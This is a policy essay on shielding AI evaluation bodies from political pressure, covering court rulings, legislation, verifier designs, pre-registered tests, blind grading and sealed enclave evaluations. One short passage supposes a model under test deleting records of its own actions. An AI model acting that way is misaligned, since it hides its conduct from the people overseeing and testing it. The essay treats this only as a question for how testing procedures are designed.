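How much risk from AI a country should accept is a political question, and voters can remove a president but not a commissioner. Suppose a president wins an election after promising tighter limits on models that could help someone make a biological weapon. Under the old system, three commissioners appointed by the previous president could have kept the looser limits for years. If voters had chosen looser limits instead, the commissioners could have kept the strict ones. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning that dividing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility", because it makes it harder for the public to know whom to blame.

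Roberts also doubted that these agencies had ever been truly independent, because officials who don't answer to the president often end up deferring to Congress. James Burnham, a lawyer who served in both Trump administrations, similarly argued in an NPR interview that every agency has to belong to one of the three branches of government (Michigan Public, *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent*, 2026).

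Appointing experts doesn't remove the problem. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified AI evaluators that overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading developers, and they cite a warning that shared social circles and ideas could produce an ideological "monoculture". If these evaluators were also protected from removal, an election would offer no remedy to a conservative who thought they leaned left or a progressive who thought they were too close to the industry.

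This argument is strong support for letting elected officials set thresholds and impose sanctions, but much weaker support for letting them control the measurements. Voters can judge a president's decision to allow a risky model only if they get an honest account of the risk, and a president who can rewrite that account escapes the blame that Roberts wants presidents to bear. The argument also depends on voters knowing who gave an order, and they would probably never learn of a private request to soften a finding.

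### What is left for a body that only measures?

Roberts didn't define executive power, and he acknowledged that some offices have none. He cited a 1976 ruling, *Buckley v. Valeo*, that contrasted the power to sue people with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) notes that Roberts also said an agency exercises executive power when it carries out Congress's instructions against private parties. A body that tests models with their developers' consent and then publishes the scores arguably doesn't do that. This would be harder to argue if the body could force developers to hand over their models.

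The passage in *Buckley* described powers that help Congress make laws, so it best fits an office that reports to Congress, as the Government Accountability Office does. The GAO's head serves a 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove in this way can't carry out the law. A similar office for AI could publish a finding that a model was dangerous without the president's approval, but an executive branch official under the president's control would have to decide whether to block the model.

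Congress can pressure its own offices too. Its Office of Technology Assessment advised members on scientific questions from the 1970s until 1995, when a new Republican majority stopped funding it and it closed.

Congress might also be able to give CAISI some protection within the Commerce Department. CAISI's head answers to the Commerce Secretary and so probably counts as an "inferior officer", an official supervised by a more senior one. Since 1886, the Supreme Court has let Congress limit the dismissal of such officials when a department head appoints them. Bednar (2026), in *Slaughter's Silence*, argues that the only defensible reading of the new ruling preserves this power. But he notes that Roberts wrote about the president's "subordinates", a much broader word, and omitted the reassurance about the civil service that he had included in an earlier case. Gillian Metzger, a law professor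 at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that the language was "exceptionally broad". A court might uphold a law protecting CAISI's director from dismissal, but Congress could not count on it.

An agency head can be fired over unwelcome findings even if the agency only measures and has no power over anyone. On 1 August 2025, President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, hours after the bureau reported weak job growth. He called the figures rigged but offered no evidence. McEntarfer had no legal protection from removal. However, the bureau's career staff produce the monthly figures by a published method and on a published timetable, so a new head would struggle to alter them unnoticed. CAISI publishes irregularly and keeps some of its benchmarks private, so similar interference there would be harder to spot.

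Other countries can still protect officials by law. In Britain, the finance minister needs the consent of a committee of MPs to dismiss the head of the Office for Budget Responsibility, which produces the official forecasts for the economy and public finances. UK AISI is part of a government department and has no such protection, but Parliament could provide it.

### Who controls each design?

| Design | Who appoints or licenses | Who pays | Who can dismiss | Who acts on a finding |
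|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing centre fixed in statute | President or Commerce Secretary | Congress, year by year | The same officials | Executive agencies |
| Measuring office under Congress | President and Senate | Congress | Congress | Executive agencies |
| Private verifier under state law | A state agency, or nobody | Usually the developer | The developer, by hiring a rival | Depends on the state |
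| Federal clearinghouse for auditors | The clearinghouse | A pool of industry fees | The clearinghouse | Other regulators |
| Institute in another country | A foreign government | Foreign taxpayers | Foreign ministers | Each country for itself |

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would write CAISI's current work into law and raise its budget to $20 million. The bill's supporters wanted more money, but a House rule stopped them from exceeding a ceiling set by the committee that controls spending. Transformer argued in July that the bill would help protect CAISI from political influence and make it harder for a hostile administration to get rid of it. A statute would make it harder for a Commerce Secretary to abandon CAISI's duties or change them by press release, but a president could still replace the director and Congress could still underfund the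 centre. The House Science Committee considered the bill in late June. By 17 September, none of the 11 AI bills that House committees had approved over the summer had reached the full House, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

The bill also asks for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST. Some members of Congress have discussed moving it to another department, such as Energy, State or War, because Commerce exists to promote business and might go easy on American developers. That concern is reasonable, but the War Department is in court against Anthropic, whose models CAISI tests, so moving CAISI there could bias it against that company.

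Congress could also change how a regulator makes decisions. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of members to be present, or more than a bare majority of votes. If a five-member AI board had three members from the president's party and needed four votes to declare a model unsafe, at least one member of the other party would have to agree. But the president could now fire both minority members and leave their seats empty, as Trump has done at the FTC. The four-vote rule that protects developers from a partisan verdict would then prevent the three remaining members from declaring any model unsafe, even when a warning was justified.

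### Scientific-integrity rules and Hurricane Dorian

Many federal agencies have scientific-integrity rules, which forbid officials to suppress or distort findings for political reasons. *Slaughter* leaves these rules in place because they don't limit the president's power to dismiss anyone. Their best-known test was at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather agency, which, like CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department.

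On 1 September 2019, as Hurricane Dorian approached the American coast, President Trump tweeted that Alabama was among the states likely to be hit harder than expected. About 20 minutes later, NOAA's forecasters in Birmingham tweeted that Alabama would see no impact. Forecasts at the time gave a small corner of the state a slight chance of strong winds, so the forecasters' tweet was a little too certain, but it was far more accurate than the president's. The storm stayed well to the east of Alabama.

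Three days later, Trump showed reporters a forecast map on which someone had extended the danger zone into Alabama with a marker pen. The acting White House chief of staff, Mick Mulvaney, then wrote to Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross that the president wanted a correction, an explanation or both. On 6 September, NOAA published an unsigned statement criticising the Birmingham forecasters for speaking "in absolute terms".

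NOAA's scientists complained under the integrity rules, and the agency asked the National Academy of Public Administration, an outside body, to investigate. The investigation's findings, which NOAA released in June 2020, were that its acting head, Neil Jacobs, and its communications director, Julie Roberts, had broken the rules by issuing the statement without involving the Birmingham office. Neither was punished, and the rules didn't cover the Commerce officials who had passed on the pressure. In July 2025, NOAA put Stephen Volz, the official who had overseen the investigation, on leave, but said the reason had nothing to do with Dorian. That October, the Senate confirmed Jacobs as head of NOAA, after he had told senators that he would handle such a situation differently.

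The rules therefore made the facts public within nine months but did little to deter the people responsible. They would probably do less for AI evaluation. Everyone could see that Hurricane Dorian had missed Alabama, but if officials softened a warning about a model and no attack followed, nobody would know whether the testers had been right to worry.

Integrity rules also depend on staff who are willing to complain. Bednar cites a recent survey in which only 22.5% of federal employees were confident they could report a suspected violation of the law without retaliation, compared with 72% in a similar survey in 2024. The surveys weren't identical, but the drop is too large to dismiss. In May 2025, Trump ordered each agency to put a senior political appointee in charge of handling alleged violations of its scientific standards. The order sensibly asks for openness about data and uncertainty.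 But in a case like Dorian, the complaint could go to a colleague of the person who gave the instruction.

### Private verifiers and state licences

States have turned to private testers instead. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification organisations (IVOs). In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, he argues that AI changes too fast for fixed rules and that a competitive market of verifiers would keep up better. Competition could also limit political misuse, because an official who wanted a particular verdict would have to influence several organisations.

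California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate organisations as IVOs if they can show expertise, independence and documented methods. Developers don't have to use one. In May, Connecticut passed a law creating a pilot scheme in which its Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs to check AI systems against standards the state sets. A company that passes can use the result to support its case in a civil lawsuit, so a lenient verdict could hurt the person suing. Illinois went further in July with a law that requires large frontier developers to have an annual audit from 2028, covering only catastrophic risks. The auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of the developer, but the law names no agency to decide who meets those tests.

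A licensing agency can favour verifiers who share its politics. Under a bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025, the attorney general, who wins office in a partisan election, would license independent verification organisations (IVOs) and could revoke an IVO's licence if it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Each IVO would choose which risks to assess, so an attorney general of either party could favour IVOs that check AI systems for opinions the party dislikes.

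Something similar has happened with the private bodies that accredit American colleges. The federal Education Department decides which accreditors to recognise, and students can get federal aid only at colleges with a recognised accreditor. In 2016, under President Obama, the department dropped an accreditor called ACICS, which had approved two large for-profit college chains that later collapsed. President Trump's education secretary restored it in 2018, after a judge found that the department had ignored some of the evidence. President Biden's department dropped it again in 2022. ACICS had a poor record, so dropping it was defensible. But its recognition still changed with each president, and a federally licensed AI verifier could face the same uncertainty.

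Whoever pays a verifier can influence it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that, with so few, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. A private verifier that earned equal fees from all five would lose a fifth of its income if one client left, which would put pressure on even a scrupulous verifier.

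### A clearinghouse to assign the auditors

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a federal clearinghouse to make auditors less dependent on the developers they audit. It would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers who opt in, and assign auditors to them. Developers would still pay for the audits, but they couldn't choose a friendly auditor or threaten to replace a strict one.

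An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat gives good reason to think this would help. Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories over two years. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The researchers changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than judgments about whether a model might deceive its users.

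The Federation cites *Slaughter* as one reason to rely on private auditors, since it expects federal agencies to become more partisan. But the proposed federal clearinghouse would have the same weakness, because a president could probably dismiss its leaders. Something similar has happened at the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. Its members answer to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which dismissed the board's chairman in 2021, under Biden. In 2025, under Trump, the commission's new chairman got a later head of the board to resign. A politicised clearinghouse could send its harshest auditor to a company the president disliked, though random assignment would make that difficult. And because the fee is opt-in, a developer who expected a bad result could stay out.

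### Evaluators in several countries

Testers in another country don't depend on the American president for their jobs. Suppose three governments each have a 10% chance of pressing their own evaluators into the wrong verdict on a model, and suppose these failures are independent. If one failing verdict is enough to condemn the model, the chance that politics will condemn a safe one is

1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%.

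If all three must fail the model before anyone acts, the chance that politics will clear a dangerous one is also 27%. If two out of three decide, the chance of either error falls to

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%.

Real evaluators aren't so independent. In the international joint exercises that Adan and colleagues reviewed, the institutes in charge also ran the models. In one exercise, Kenya's institute wrote tasks about fraud and translated test data into Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran any models. If a report carries the names of ten institutes but one of them designed the scoring, a slant in the scoring will affect the whole report. Separate tests are more reassuring. For example, CAISI and UK AISI tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability separately and reached similar conclusions.

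Foreign testers also need access to the models. On its face, the June 2026 export-control directive against Anthropic applied to British government testers too, so the government that issued it could shut out the people best placed to check its decision.

### Three bills in Congress

Federal lawmakers have proposed three bills, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, that would create a much more powerful evaluation body than CAISI (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. After *Slaughter*, Congress probably couldn't stop the president from firing the head of such a regulator at will, so any safeguard would have to come from how the bills divide the work.

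FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave the testing to IVOs, so an official who wanted to block a model would normally have to contend with a report written by someone else. That safeguard is weaker if the official's department also licenses the IVOs, as it would have under the version of FRONTIER introduced in July. That version covered only catastrophic risks, which would have made it hard to fail a model for its opinions. The revised bill sets no binding federal safety standards, which gives developers more freedom but could leave a blocked developer without a clear rule to cite in its defence.

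MONITOR, a proposal from Democratic senator Adam Schiff, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. An official could therefore hurt a company by delaying a decision, as the FDA did for years with Plan B.

SAFE would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies release them or even use them internally. Those evaluators wouldn't depend on developers for their income, so they should be harder to capture and more likely to stop a dangerous model. But the government would set the standards, run the tests and decide whether to block the release, which is the least separation of the three. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improve. Such a limit could prevent a catastrophe, but it could also hold back one company while its rivals caught up.

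None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so a state could keep checking models that a friendly federal regulator had cleared. A state with its own political aims could also add tests. Hashim and colleagues mention no clause in the bills that would forbid officials from judging a model by its opinions.

According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft bill circulated by Anthropic would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. This high threshold would make it hard to invent a pretext for blocking a model. But Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that it could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today. As a developer, Anthropic also has an interest in a high threshold.

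None of these proposals was law on 4 December 2026. SAFE was still a discussion draft with one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy. FRONTIER had started with support from both parties, as *Congress moves at tech pace* describes, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the original bill with the Democrat Lori Trahan, hadn't formally joined the revised one. Bills that don't pass by 3 January, when this Congress ends, will have to start again in the next one. Even if SAFE became law, the Commerce Secretary would get the power to issue emergency halting orders almost at once, while most of the law, including most of the testing meant to justify those orders, would take effect only after 18 months.

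### The White House plan for outside auditors

The White House is moving faster than Congress. On 3 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. Their promise builds on a voluntary accord that companies signed with Trump in September.

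If the auditors work independently, the plan could give the public a second opinion that doesn't come from a government agency. But the companies will hire their own auditors, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. The accord is an agreement with the president, not a law, so Trump or a successor could change what the White House expects without Congress. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with the White House might choose an auditor the administration liked, even if no official asked it to. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

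## Which procedures would limit or expose political judgments?

A testing body's procedures affect how easily an official can distort its results, whoever employs the testers. Suppose a government testing body is about to review Heron, a fictional AI model whose developer has publicly criticised the governing party. A rival model, Osprey, belongs to one of the party's donors. A minister wants the body to call Heron unsafe and to clear Osprey. The testers are honest, but the minister can replace their director.

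### Before anyone sees a score

The law should first define which hazards count. A closed list for Heron might cover help with biological and chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and attempts to escape human control. The law could also bar findings based on lawful opinions. The minister then couldn't fail Heron for its answers about immigration, but could still use a security finding as a pretext.

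A closed list gives little protection if its terms are vague. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu that isn't law, lists the incidents that would let the government order a model's shutdown. One is unintended behaviour that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, which is fairly precise. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, this definition could cover a chatbot that keeps praising an opposition candidate after its developer told it to stay neutral.

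The same criteria should decide whether Heron and Osprey face a review at all. Lieu's bill covers AI systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them. These thresholds apply regardless of a company's politics, but the bill also requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to update the definitions every year, and a hostile secretary could rewrite them to target one company. Testers could also apply the same criteria with unequal effort, so they need to fix the number of attempts per request in advance.

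Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to write a test plan before testing begins, recording the question, the model version, the methods and the evidence they need. Evaluators would have to justify any later change, and their pay would depend on following the plan. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), which deals with AI agents that do research, proposes also fixing the stopping rule and the statistical analysis in advance. It would give evaluators an error budget, too. Every audit they start would use up part of it, even one they abandon, so they couldn't keep trying until they got the result they wanted.

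Suppose the body accepts a 5% chance of wrongly failing a safe model and divides it equally among 20 independent tests. Each test may then have a 0.25% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9975^20 ≈ 4.9%.

With a 5% chance in each test, it would be about 64%. The stricter standard also makes each test more likely to miss a real danger unless the testers use more prompts.

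A cryptographic commitment lets the body prove when it wrote the plan without revealing what is in it. The body puts the questions, scoring guide and threshold in a file, adds a long random number, and runs it all through a function that produces a short fingerprint. It publishes the fingerprint before the test. Afterwards, it gives the file to a court or reviewer, who can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) names two requirements: the fingerprint must reveal nothing about the contents, and it must be practically impossible to find different contents that match it. Without the random number, someone could discover a threshold by trying every percentage.

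The developer can commit to its model in the same way, so that it can't get a cautious version of Heron approved and then sell a looser one. It should commit before it sees any test questions. In the certification process the paper describes, the developer sees the audit data first and could adjust the model to fit it.

A minister could still cheat by having the body publish three fingerprints, for plans with thresholds of 3%, 5% and 7%, and later reveal only the convenient plan. Requiring the body to list every fingerprint in a public register and later reveal every plan would prevent this, but it wouldn't help if the body wrote a slanted plan in the first place.

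*Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) warns that people who write test questions after a model appears can pick ones that favour or handicap it. The paper proposes writing the questions before the release, giving them to all eligible models at the same time, and then discarding them. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) proposes a similar exam with public rules and secret questions. Heron and Osprey would answer the same questions on the same day, which is awkward if their developers plan to launch them months apart.

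### Grading without names

The testers now shuffle the two models' answers and remove the names, so that a grader can't mark Heron harshly because of who made it. *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to worry about such bias. AI models agreed less with the same statements when a label said that the author was "a person from China", most sharply on international politics, where agreement fell by about 24% for a DeepSeek model, 14% for xAI's Grok 2 and under 3% for OpenAI's o3-mini. A grader evidently needn't favour the country where it was built. But these models were rating opinions, not judging whether answers were dangerous.

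*Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (Pardasani and Singh, 2026) tested grading more directly and found weaker results. Seven models scored other models' answers to 58 questions, once without the name of the model that wrote the answer and once with it. Across the two main categories, factual and subjective, the name made a statistically significant difference in three of 36 combinations of grader, answering model and category. Chance alone would produce about two. Some narrower groups of questions showed larger shifts. For example, on questions about the international dispute over computer chips, Z.ai's GLM 5.1 gave an Indian model seven more points when the name was shown. But testing many small groups tends to produce false positives. The case for blind grading therefore rests partly on how little effort it takes.

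Graders may recognise a model by its style or because an answer mentions the model's maker. The testers can check this by asking graders to guess which model wrote each answer. With two models, graders who can't tell them apart should guess right about half the time, so a rate of 80% would mean the blinding has failed.

Pardasani and Singh also want each grader to commit to a score before learning the author's name. They built a prototype that records these commitments on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. The record would stop a grader from changing a score after a call from a minister, though a dated copy held by an outside body would probably work as well. Neither method helps if a grader objects to what an answer says, because that grader will mark it down whoever wrote it.

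Before the main test, two people practise on 100 difficult answers, 50 from each model. Each marks 30 as unsafe, and they agree on 80. That sounds high, but two people marking at random at those rates would both choose "unsafe" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3) and both choose "safe" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). They would therefore agree on 58% by chance. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the graders achieved:

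κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42 ≈ 0.52.

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A common rule of thumb calls 0.52 "moderate".

These figures mean that both graders marked the same 20 answers unsafe, and that each marked ten more that the other thought safe. An official could report that 20% of the answers were unsafe by counting only those that both graders marked unsafe, or 40% by counting those that either did. Low agreement gives an official this kind of choice, but it doesn't show that either grader was biased.

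To look for bias, the testers have to check which model's answers the graders disagreed about. Suppose both graders failed the same 20 answers, ten from Heron and ten from Osprey, and each also failed ten answers that the other passed. If each grader's extra ten were split evenly between the models, the likeliest problem is a vague scoring guide. But if nine of the first grader's extra ten were Heron's and nine of the second's were Osprey's, the first grader failed 19 of Heron's answers and 11 of Osprey's, and the second did the reverse. Kappa is 0.52 in both cases, but luck would produce a split as lopsided as the second only about once in 900 tries. Even that split may only mean that the graders differ in how strictly they judge code, if one model writes more of it.

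High agreement doesn't rule out bias either, since two graders with the same prejudice will agree. Kappa also tends to fall when unsafe answers are rare. If each grader marks five of 100 answers unsafe and they agree on 94, kappa is only about 0.37. Testers should therefore consider how many unsafe answers they expect when they set a minimum kappa in the test plan. If the graders fall short of it, the testers can rewrite the guide and try again on new answers.

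### From a score to a verdict

In the main test, Heron complies with 34 of 500 harmful requests, or 6.8%. Under the plan, a model fails if its whole 95% confidence interval lies above 5% and passes if the whole interval lies below 5%. Heron's interval runs from about 4.9% to 9.4%, so its result is inconclusive. Osprey complies with 33 requests, and its result is also inconclusive. Without the plan, the minister could have called Heron's score a failure and Osprey's acceptable.

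The minister phones the director to ask why the body hasn't failed Heron. If staff must log every contact with officials, outsiders can later see who called, when, and what they wanted. American agencies must already disclose improper private contacts in certain formal proceedings. In *Portland Audubon Society v. Endangered Species Committee* (1993), environmental groups accused the White House of pressing officials to allow logging in a threatened owl's habitat, and a federal appeals court held that the ban on such contacts covered the president and White House staff. These rules don't cover ordinary AI testing, so lawmakers would have to extend them. A log would still miss conversations that nobody writes down and pressure that the minister puts directly on the developer.

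The plan allows one retest of an inconclusive result. Kalkar and colleagues would give disputed findings to a panel that took no part in the original evaluation. They would pay for it from a reserve that neither the companies nor the first evaluators could block. The panel needs its own requests, because rerunning the first set would reproduce any slant in it. In this case, Heron complies with 36 of the panel's 500 new requests. Over both tests, it complied with 70 of 1,000, or 7%, with an interval from about 5.6% to 8.8%, so it fails. Looking at the data twice makes a false alarm slightly more likely, and the error budget has to allow for that. A developer that the government dislikes can still have an unsafe model, and the retest makes that verdict more credible.

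The body then has to give its reasons. Kalkar and colleagues want each report to connect its conclusions to the evidence, explain conflicting results and state what the evaluators couldn't assess. They would also accept "insufficient evidence" as a valid outcome, so that a developer couldn't pass by withholding information. If the body gave written reasons for both models, the minister would struggle to punish Heron for something the body had excused in Osprey. Staff who disagree could publish a dissent, much as the FDA reviewers' dated memos later helped expose interference over Plan B. But staff who fear for their jobs may stay silent, and those who share a bias will see nothing to object to.

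A deadline would stop the minister from delaying Heron indefinitely with extra checks, but the law also has to say what happens if the body misses it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, an understaffed body could clear a dangerous model, but if it counts as refusal, the minister can block Heron by doing nothing. A safer rule would probably require the body to publish its findings so far by the due date, explain the delay and hand the case to the panel. Deadlines can also be too short, and developers have reportedly given outside evaluators too little time to reach confident conclusions.

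Heron's developer can appeal the finding to the panel, or fix the problem and ask for another test. An appeal can correct a mistake against Heron but not one in Osprey's favour, so someone else, such as a consumer group or another evaluation body, would need the right to challenge a pass.

Under the same proposal, the developer and the oversight body would get the full report, while the public would get a statement of what the evaluators tested, the overall result and its limitations. Every evaluation would produce such a statement, so the minister couldn't hide a failure by Osprey. But policymakers and standards bodies would receive only anonymous totals, which wouldn't show whether Heron had faced more tests or a longer wait than its rival. The body should publish the number of tests and the waiting time for each developer by name.

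### What testers have already tried

| Procedure | Status in AI testing |
|---|---|
| Choosing tests before seeing scores | CAISI did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Testing by a second body | CAISI and UK AISI separately tested GLM-5.2's hacking ability |
| Blind grading | Small experiment by Pardasani and Singh |
| Sealed tests of closed models | Small pilots in 2024 and 2026 |
| Public register of test plans | Proposal |
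| Log of contacts with officials | Proposal, adapted from formal hearings |
| Outside panel for disputed findings | Proposal by Kalkar and colleagues |
| Exam questions published afterwards | Proposal in *LLM Olympiad* |
| Security-cleared outside assessors | Proposal |
| Emergency orders that expire | Proposal |

Testers can adopt the first four procedures themselves. Most of the others would need officials or legislatures to accept limits on their own power, which may be why they are still proposals.

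### Secret tests that outsiders can check

Publishing every question would let anyone check for slant, but it would also show criminals which requests work and let developers train their models to pass. Training on test questions is well documented. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong signs of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models, and another that found such leaks inflate scores more in larger models.

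Delayed publication is a partial answer. *LLM Olympiad* proposes releasing the questions and testing software after each exam so that outsiders can rerun it. A body that tests hacking skills could wait to publish its puzzles until software makers had fixed the flaws they exploit. But some material about biological weapons will never be safe to publish, and evidence of slant may come out only after an election or a product launch. Writing new questions for each exam also costs money and makes scores harder to compare over time.

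Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, tried to keep both the questions and the model secret. They used a secure enclave, a computing environment in which the chip encrypts the memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Each side first gets a signed fingerprint of the enclave's software and checks that it matches the software they agreed to run. The developer then sends in the model, the evaluator sends in the questions, and both approve the code. The enclave runs the test and releases the results, and the operator shuts it down.

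In the 2026 pilot, the evaluation group AVERI and the industry consortium MLCommons tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private prompts covering weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and other hazards. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context. A much smaller trial in 2024, with UK AISI and Anthropic, used GPT-2, a model from 2019, and five rows of a biology dataset.

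The pilot showed that the method can work, but it required a lot of trust in Google. Rewriting Gemini to use only open-source components would have taken too much engineering, so AVERI accepted some code it couldn't inspect. Google also owned the cloud service and verified the enclave's signed report. The method normally protects users as long as the cloud company and the chip maker don't conspire against them. An evaluator who distrusted Google would probably want a different cloud company and an independent check of the software. The pilot also used only one specialised chip, while the largest models need many.

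A sealed test stops a developer from training on the questions. If the body has also committed to the questions in advance, officials can't swap them later. But sealing also hides slanted questions, so if a government tested political content this way, the developer couldn't see which opinions the testers had counted as harmful.

Someone independent therefore has to read the questions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the June 2026 executive order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it. The paper proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure buildings and suitable staff and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would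 still make the final decision. The paper also asks NIST to publish the criteria for "trusted partners", which would make it harder to secretly favour a party or company.

These reforms would be easier to make before the classified test has legal force. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points out that the order already creates the kind of benchmark a compulsory system would need.

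The research centres are independent of developers but not of the government, which pays for their work. The Defense Department would choose them, and it is fighting Anthropic in court. The executive branch also controls security clearances. In 2025, President Trump revoked Joe Biden's access to classified information, citing Biden's 2021 decision to end Trump's intelligence briefings. Members of Congress don't need clearances, so a committee with members from both parties could also inspect the questions. They would need technical advice, but they could see without it if a hacking test contained questions about immigration.

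### Dangers that aren't on the list

A closed list could leave testers unable to act on a danger that nobody foresaw. Suppose someone testing Heron's hacking ability notices it deleting records of its own actions, a behavior the test plan doesn't mention. Ignoring this would be reckless. But if testers can fail a model for anything they notice, an official can ask them to keep looking until they find a reason to fail it.

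Kalkar and colleagues suggest that reports should separate the results of planned tests from those of exploratory work. Building on this, the law could let testers investigate and warn about anything dangerous, but require a new planned test before anyone imposes a penalty. Testers would register a test for deleted records, write new tasks, and give them to both Osprey and Heron. This might take days, while changing the official list could take months. An official could still call an unwelcome opinion a "new danger", so the ban on judging lawful opinions would have to cover exploratory findings too.

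### Emergency orders that expire

Sometimes even a few days would be too long for the government to wait for a retest and an appeal, for example if Heron were helping attackers shut down hospitals. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls government approval of advanced models a sound policy but warns that administrative procedures may be too slow for AI.

Lieu's bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model. The company would then have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. Within 60 days of receiving the order, the company could also ask a federal appeals court to review it.

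The bill also contains an unusual protection against misuse of an evaluation. Before issuing an order, the secretary must determine that an incident has already happened outside structured testing, so a bad test score alone couldn't justify one. But this also means the government couldn't use the power to prevent a first disaster that testers saw coming. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no deadline for the report the secretary must send to Congress. A secretary who wanted to hurt a company could therefore keep its model offline until a court intervened.

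An expiry date would put the burden of justifying controls back on the government. American courts already use one for temporary restraining orders issued without notice to the other side. These last no more than 14 days unless the judge extends them for good cause and records the reasons, or the other side agrees to a longer period. Under a similar rule, the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models would have lapsed on 26 June unless the government had stated its evidence. The government lifted them four days after that, so the rule might not have saved Anthropic much time. But it would have given outsiders either a written justification or a clear sign that the government didn't have one.

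Officials can turn renewal into a formality. Under a 1976 law, national emergencies in the United States end after a year unless the president renews them. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in 1979, and presidents of both parties have renewed it more than 40 times. An expiry date for AI orders would therefore work better if renewal required more recent evidence and approval from someone other than the official who issued the order.

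The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. These limits would apply whatever legal authority the government used. Otherwise, an official who disliked the procedure could turn to export controls, as the government did in June.

Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been unable to cancel an executive decision by its own vote, so an override would normally require a new law, which the president could veto. Congress could avoid this problem by making orders expire unless it votes to continue them. The Republican senator Mike Lee proposed such a rule for national emergencies in 2019, with a 30-day limit. But a divided Congress might let a justified order lapse and put a dangerous model back on the market. A judge could decide faster and examine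 sensitive test results in private.
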